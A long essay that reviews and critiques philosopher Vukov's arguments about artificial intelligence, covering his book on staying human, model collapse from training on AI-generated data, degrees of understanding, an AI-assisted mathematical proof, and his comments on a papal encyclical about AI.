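- It can do only the task its makers trained it for.
- Even its programmers can't fully explain how it works.
- It knows only the world of its training data.

Vukov says ChatGPT's task is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. A recipe from ChatGPT will therefore look like a recipe, but the dish may not taste good. When he asked it for a poem about nostalgia, he got a string of clichés with predictable rhymes.

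This was a fair introduction, but it left out a lot even in 2024. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which rewarded helpful answers as well as human-sounding ones. Vukov compares training to a pilot turning thousands of unlabeled knobs more or less at random until the plane flies straight, but training actually involves calculating which way to turn each knob to reduce the error.

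The limits Vukov described on AI's tasks and knowledge are now the most outdated part of his account. AI agents can search the web, run programs and work through long tasks on their own. His point about opacity has held up much better. None of this refutes his main argument, which is about what AI is and would apply even to a very capable machine. But readers in 2024 could take a bad AI-written poem as evidence that something was missing, and that kind of evidence is getting weaker.

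### The functionalist's reply

Gustafson (2025), of Creighton University's marketing and management department, reviewed the book for *International Studies in Catholic Education*. But several of the most useful challenges to its argument come from functionalism or from people who were discussing other subjects.

A functionalist can answer the second step, because functionalism doesn't imply that anything that talks like a person has a person's mind. On this view, a state is grief only if it has the right causes and the right effects on everything else its owner thinks and does. A chatbot that writes a sympathy note has lost nobody, and it will plan a child's birthday party a moment later without any change of mood. So the functionalist can say that no state behind the note has the causes and effects of grief.

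Vukov would say that a machine with a state that did everything grief does would still lack something, and the functionalist would disagree. Our reactions to ChatGPT's essays can't settle this, because ChatGPT is not such a machine. But the question is becoming less remote. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has said that researchers find states inside AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he doesn't know what this means. National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* quotes him in a discussion of Leo XIV's encyclical, which also denies that AI has experiences.

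Some of what people miss may have little to do with minds. A perfect forgery of a painting also lacks something, because the artist never touched it. Someone who learns that ChatGPT wrote a cousin's thank-you note may simply be disappointed that the cousin didn't bother to write it. Vukov's work with Lassiter on the lineages of mental powers could help him here, since an AI's ability to write has a very different history from a person's. But a different history would only make it a different ability, and Vukov wants to show that the intelligence isn't "the real deal".

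### Bodies, souls and other minds

Vukov told Crux that an AI doesn't have a body "right now". Engineers could give it one by putting the software in a robot, so it matters what kind of body he means. In *Incarnation*, Wolfendale distinguishes several versions of the claim that intelligence needs a living body. Some people think living matter is special in itself, while others think a mind needs organic unity or the adaptability that comes from evolution. Vukov seems closest to organic unity, because he denies that the human body merely houses a soul, and a robot would only house its software.

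This deals with the robot, but the argument still depends mostly on the soul. Vukov says that people who aren't Christians can adopt his view, and Aristotle held something like it long before Christianity. But a reader who doesn't believe in souls will still want a reason to believe in them. The Register's commentary mentions one theological reason for denying that machines are conscious: the Church's teaching that God creates each human soul directly. On that view, engineers couldn't make a soul, though it wouldn't follow that God could never give one to a machine.

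In March 2024, Prusak's *Vatican research group's book outlines AI's 'brave new world'* raised another objection to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book by the AI Research Group, to which Vukov belongs. If robots eventually behave exactly as people do, and their behavior is no evidence that they are conscious, then other people's behavior would seem to be no evidence of consciousness either. We would then have to doubt that our friends and families have minds.

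Prusak doesn't think today's AI is conscious, or in the same class as his dog, let alone his wife. But he was dissatisfied when the group replied by insisting that AI has no subjective grasp of reality. He also found it strange for the book to allow that God could make a machine conscious, as though consciousness could be dropped into an object, like life into Pinocchio.

Vukov could give a better reply, which is that we think other people are conscious partly because they behave as we do, but also because they have bodies and brains like ours and began life as we did. A robot would share only the behavior, so someone could doubt that it was conscious without doubting that other people are. This reply fits his emphasis on the body and doesn't depend on religion. But it supports only doubt about the robot, while Vukov concludes that its intelligence would definitely be artificial.

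### Which tasks to keep

Prusak suggests starting with friendship instead of consciousness, and asking what human friends give each other that AI can't. Much of Vukov's practical advice already takes this approach and doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. In CatholicPhilly's *As AI ascends, humans must keep it real and Catholic teaching can* (2025), he says Amazon's book recommendations are very good, but he might still ask a friend because he wants to keep the friendship. He also suggests sometimes driving without GPS.

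Vukov doesn't want people to reject AI. He compares it to the internet, which hardly anyone could avoid entirely, and asks readers to work out which chores they can hand over and which they should keep. He told Crux that there are no clear red lines, and recommended "quiet personal acts of resistance", such as writing a thank-you note or an email without AI. He was firmer that the Church should not use language models to write its documents or homilies. He also gives Catholics a religious reason to limit their use of AI. He believes that God meets people in the sacraments through their humanity, and that they will find this harder to appreciate if they live mostly through simulations.

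In the Camosy interview, Vukov approved of using ChatGPT to write emails quickly and spend more time with one's family. This is compatible with his other advice if some emails are chores and others are part of a friendship, but only the sender can tell which are which. Once people know that AI can write a personal note, they may wonder whether it wrote the ones they receive. The Jesuit podcast episode *Does AI Make You Less Human?* presents this loss of trust as one of the threats Vukov sees to staying human.

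Agents make these choices harder to notice. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's personal agents can now send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Someone who wants to keep writing to friends personally may have to decide that when setting up the agent, before they have a particular letter to write.

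## What has Vukov done on AI beyond the 2024 book?

In his research papers on AI, all co-written, Vukov asks what happens to AI's output as developers train it on more and more AI-generated data, and what it would take for an AI to understand something. Neither question depends on whether anyone has a soul, so secular readers may find this work easier to assess than *Staying Human*.

### The Ouroboros effect

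"The Ouroboros Threat" (2023), a group commentary by Vukov and his co-authors in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, compares generative AI that learns increasingly from AI-generated data to the ouroboros, a mythical snake that eats its own tail. They returned to the idea in "The Ouroboros Effect and Heterodox Domains" (2025), a full article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the effect produces output that is "boilerplate" or "biased".

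An invented example shows how boilerplate could come about. Suppose there are 1,000 soup recipes on the web and five of them use an unusual herb. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would put the herb in one recipe out of 200. If it wrote 200 new recipes, there would be a 37 percent chance (0.995 to the 200th power) that none of them contained the herb. In that case, a second model trained only on the new recipes could not learn that the herb belongs in soup. Real chatbots usually favor likely words over unlikely ones, which would make the herb disappear faster.

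Bias can grow in much the same way. If 60 percent of the original texts call a nurse "she", a model that favors the more likely word might write "she" 80 percent of the time. The next model, trained on that output, would start from 80 percent.

Experiments support the basic mechanism. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, trained a series of language models on text from their predecessors. The output got worse with each generation, and the rarer features of the original data tended to disappear first. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the damage stayed limited when they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. This seems closer to what developers do, since the human writing of past centuries is still available for training. The psychologist Sergey Sergeev considers two other remedies, actively curating training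 data and grounding models in interactive environments, where they can learn from something besides text.

So the effect is real, but how much harm it does depends on what else is in the training data. It also can't be the only source of boilerplate, because early versions of ChatGPT learned mostly from text written by people and still gave Vukov a clichéd poem when he asked for one about nostalgia. Training on AI-generated poems could make that problem worse.

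### Where boilerplate is good enough

Vukov and his co-authors think generative AI can still be useful in what they call bias- and boilerplate-friendly domains, where the effect poses no significant problem. For example, a landlord who needs a standard lease will be happy if it reads like every other lease, and a company wants its advertisements to be biased toward its own products.

The effect is more of a problem in heterodox domains, which build on traditions but also depart from them, and which value original contributions. In philosophy, for example, a good paper on free will has to engage with what earlier philosophers wrote, but a journal won't publish it if it only repeats them.

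It might be better to draw this line between tasks than between whole fields. The paper on free will probably needs two pages on the existing positions, and readers want a conventional summary there. The author needs originality in the reply. A lawyer has the opposite mix, with many standard contracts and an occasional case that needs a new argument.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that generative AI's ultimate effect depends on whether people passively defer to its statistical output or actively question and recombine it. For example, a philosopher could ask a chatbot for the ten most predictable objections to a thesis in order to avoid them. The output would be boilerplate but would still help with an original paper. Vukov's limit applies most clearly to someone who wants the AI to supply the originality.

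### An original result in mathematics

Mathematics looks like a heterodox domain by this definition, because mathematicians build on centuries of earlier work and care a great deal about who proved something first. That makes it a good test of the claim, and AI has recently done very well in it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he started with an easier version of the problem and then steered the search toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.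 The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two organizations that support Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

This is strong evidence against any claim that AI can't contribute to a field that values originality. Vukov and his co-authors claim only that the Ouroboros effect limits what AI can do in such fields. They could point out that a human mathematician chose the direction of the search, but the AI still made a crucial suggestion in the proof of a 167-year-old conjecture, which is hardly boilerplate.

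Their better reply is that mathematics is unusual. A proof checker determines whether a proof is correct, however familiar or strange it looks. Developers can use such checks in training, so that a model learns from its own successes without drifting toward whatever is most common. Nobody has a similar checker for a new argument about free will, let alone for a poem. If this is right, the important difference between fields is how easily people can find out whether a new idea works. Vukov's claim would then hold up fairly well for philosophy and the arts, but much less well for mathematics and programming.

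The proof also has a drawback that matters in any field where people build on each other's work. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code without a paper to explain them. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI, but the proof* (2026) calls the result unreadable to humans. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorem, but they usually also want to know why it is true.

### Degrees of understanding

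"Levels of Understanding, World Models, and Artificial Intelligence" is about that further achievement. Stephen Grimm, a philosopher at Fordham, is the first author, followed by Vukov, who earned his doctorate there, and Elissa Aminoff. According to the Helix Center, Aminoff is a psychologist at Fordham who studies how people understand visual scenes. PhilPeople lists the paper as forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*.

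The three argue that understanding comes in degrees, and that to understand something is to appreciate its modal structure. "Modal" refers to what is possible or necessary, as opposed to what merely happens to be the case. For example, a person who has memorized a subway map knows where the trains go, but one who understands the subway can also work out which trips would still be possible if the central station closed.

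They hold that understanding can grow horizontally, when a person appreciates more of the elements at a given level, or vertically, when the person reaches a deeper level. The first of the four levels is mapping the target's elements. A trainee mechanic who learns the names and positions of more engine parts is growing horizontally at that level. No amount of horizontal growth guarantees vertical growth, since she could learn every part and still not know what would happen if one failed.

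They apply this framework to both humans and AI. Researchers who ask whether an AI understands something often look for a world model, a representation inside the system that preserves the structure of what it represents. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues (not including Vukov), explains why a system's internals may matter. It describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 percent of the answers right on a test. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is time. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76 percent right.

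EQUATION can answer questions that LOOK-UP can't, even though LOOK-UP does better on test scores. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for two and a half seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 meters. The formula even works on the Moon if someone puts in the Moon's weaker gravity. EQUATION contains information about what would happen if things were different, which is roughly what Grimm, Vukov and Aminoff mean by modal structure. This doesn't settle whether EQUATION *appreciates* any of this, since a person has to know that *g* stands for gravity and that the Moon has less of it.

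*Beyond World Models* (2025) uses case studies from the philosophy of science to question whether a world model is enough for human-level understanding. A view that allows for several levels of understanding can accommodate this doubt better than a simple yes or no. A system might achieve an accurate model of a subject and still be far from understanding it as an expert does.

### Does this fit *Staying Human*?

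In the book, Vukov argues that AI's intelligence will always be artificial because an algorithm has neither a body nor a soul. The levels paper treats understanding as something people and machines might share to different degrees. These views are compatible only on some readings of "artificial".

Artificial light is real light that people have made, but an artificial flower isn't a flower. If AI's intelligence is like artificial light, it makes sense to ask how deep its understanding goes and to expect it to get deeper. A machine might even understand chess or protein folding better than most people do. But the book says that AI's intelligence isn't "the real deal", which sounds more like the flower. In that case, it would be odd to measure how deep its understanding goes.

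Vukov has at least three ways to keep both views. He could say that understanding is only one part of human intelligence, so a machine could understand a lot and still lack the other parts. This is the simplest answer, and it fits his view that the Church has never measured human worth by intelligence. But he would have to accept that a machine can really have one important part of intelligence.

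He could also argue that understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues explain that philosophers disagree about this. In their example, many people can repeat the fact that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but they grasp it much better when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The experience may only deepen an understanding they already had, or it may give them a different kind of understanding that a being without consciousness could never have. To show that machines lack a kind of understanding, Vukov would have to establish the second possibility, which is harder.

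Finally, he could appeal to how a system acquired its abilities. Chen and colleagues note that an account of understanding can include a requirement about this history, and Vukov's work with Lassiter on lineages could supply one. But this argument has the same limit as it had for AI's writing, because a different history makes a machine's understanding different from a person's without making it fake.

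### Babel and Nehemiah

PhilPeople lists no book by Vukov after *Staying Human*. It doesn't credit him with *Reclaiming Reality*, from Ignatius Press, or *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but such lists are often out of date, so he may have contributed to either one. Much of his recent work on AI has been in talks and interviews, including a lecture at Penn in autumn 2025.

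Vukov gives the fullest statement of his current views in Crux Now's *Amid challenges to 'Stay Human'* (2026), an interview about *Magnifica Humanitas*. He was pleased that Leo XIV had made AI the subject of his first encyclical. He thought it let the Church speak directly to the college students who had been booing commencement speakers for bringing up AI, and could help them work out what they were objecting to.

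Vukov particularly liked Leo's use of two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel built their tower out of pride, as a monument to themselves. Nehemiah led the returning exiles in rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem together, so that they could worship there again. Vukov takes the lesson to be that building new technology is fine if it serves the common good and the worship of God, but not if it only serves the builders' egos. He took a similar position on human enhancement, where he also wanted to avoid both enthusiasm and blanket rejection.

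The contrast is clear as a moral ideal but hard to apply. Hardly any AI company founder claims to be building Babel, and Vukov warned in *The Perils of Perfection* that people are bad at knowing their own motives. The story of Nehemiah may offer a more practical test. Many families in it repaired the wall next to their own houses, so the builders would have to live with the result. Very few of the people who will live with AI have any say in how companies build it.

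Crux also asked about Leo's work with Chris Olah of Anthropic. Vukov took the fact that Olah isn't a Christian as a sign that the encyclical was for all people of goodwill, including those in Silicon Valley. He also found it interesting that Leo had chosen someone from an AI company over a politician. He said the technology industry's power, influence and money in some ways exceed those of nation states. For the same reason, one might worry about the Church lending its moral authority to a company it may later need to criticize.

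### Small losses

Vukov told Crux Now that his concern about AI had grown. Two years earlier, he had been thinking mostly about algorithms that steer people's shopping and media choices, and about fake news and images. He still thinks these are important, but he now sees AI's spread into work and warfare as much more pressing.

He also said that it was getting harder to stay human. In his view, most things people let AI do for them, such as recommending a book on Amazon, aren't sins, but each may take away a little of a person's agency or relationships and make them "just a little bit less human". Over time, he thinks, a person who always accepts AI's help could lose a significant part of what it means to be human.

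This argument fills a gap in his 2021 paper on massive enhancement, because here the problem consists entirely of small steps. But it assumes that the losses add up and that nothing offsets them. A blind man who uses AI to read his mail gains agency because he no longer has to wait for a neighbor to do it. Someone who lets AI handle the tax return may spend the evening with friends. To know whether people are becoming less human overall, we would have to count these gains too, and it isn't obvious how to weigh them against losses such as a forgotten skill.

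Vukov advises people to discern carefully where to invite AI into their lives. That works for book recommendations, but it doesn't help much with the areas that now worry him most. Warehouse workers don't decide whether their warehouse uses AI, and civilians don't choose which weapons an army uses.

These are decisions for employers and governments, but in the interview Vukov takes no position on how governments should regulate AI and doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. None of the works on his PhilPeople page is mainly about either subject. The summary of *Staying Human* there calls AI "a real and present danger", but the dangers it lists are worsening social problems, deeper polarization, distrust, and a loss of self-understanding.
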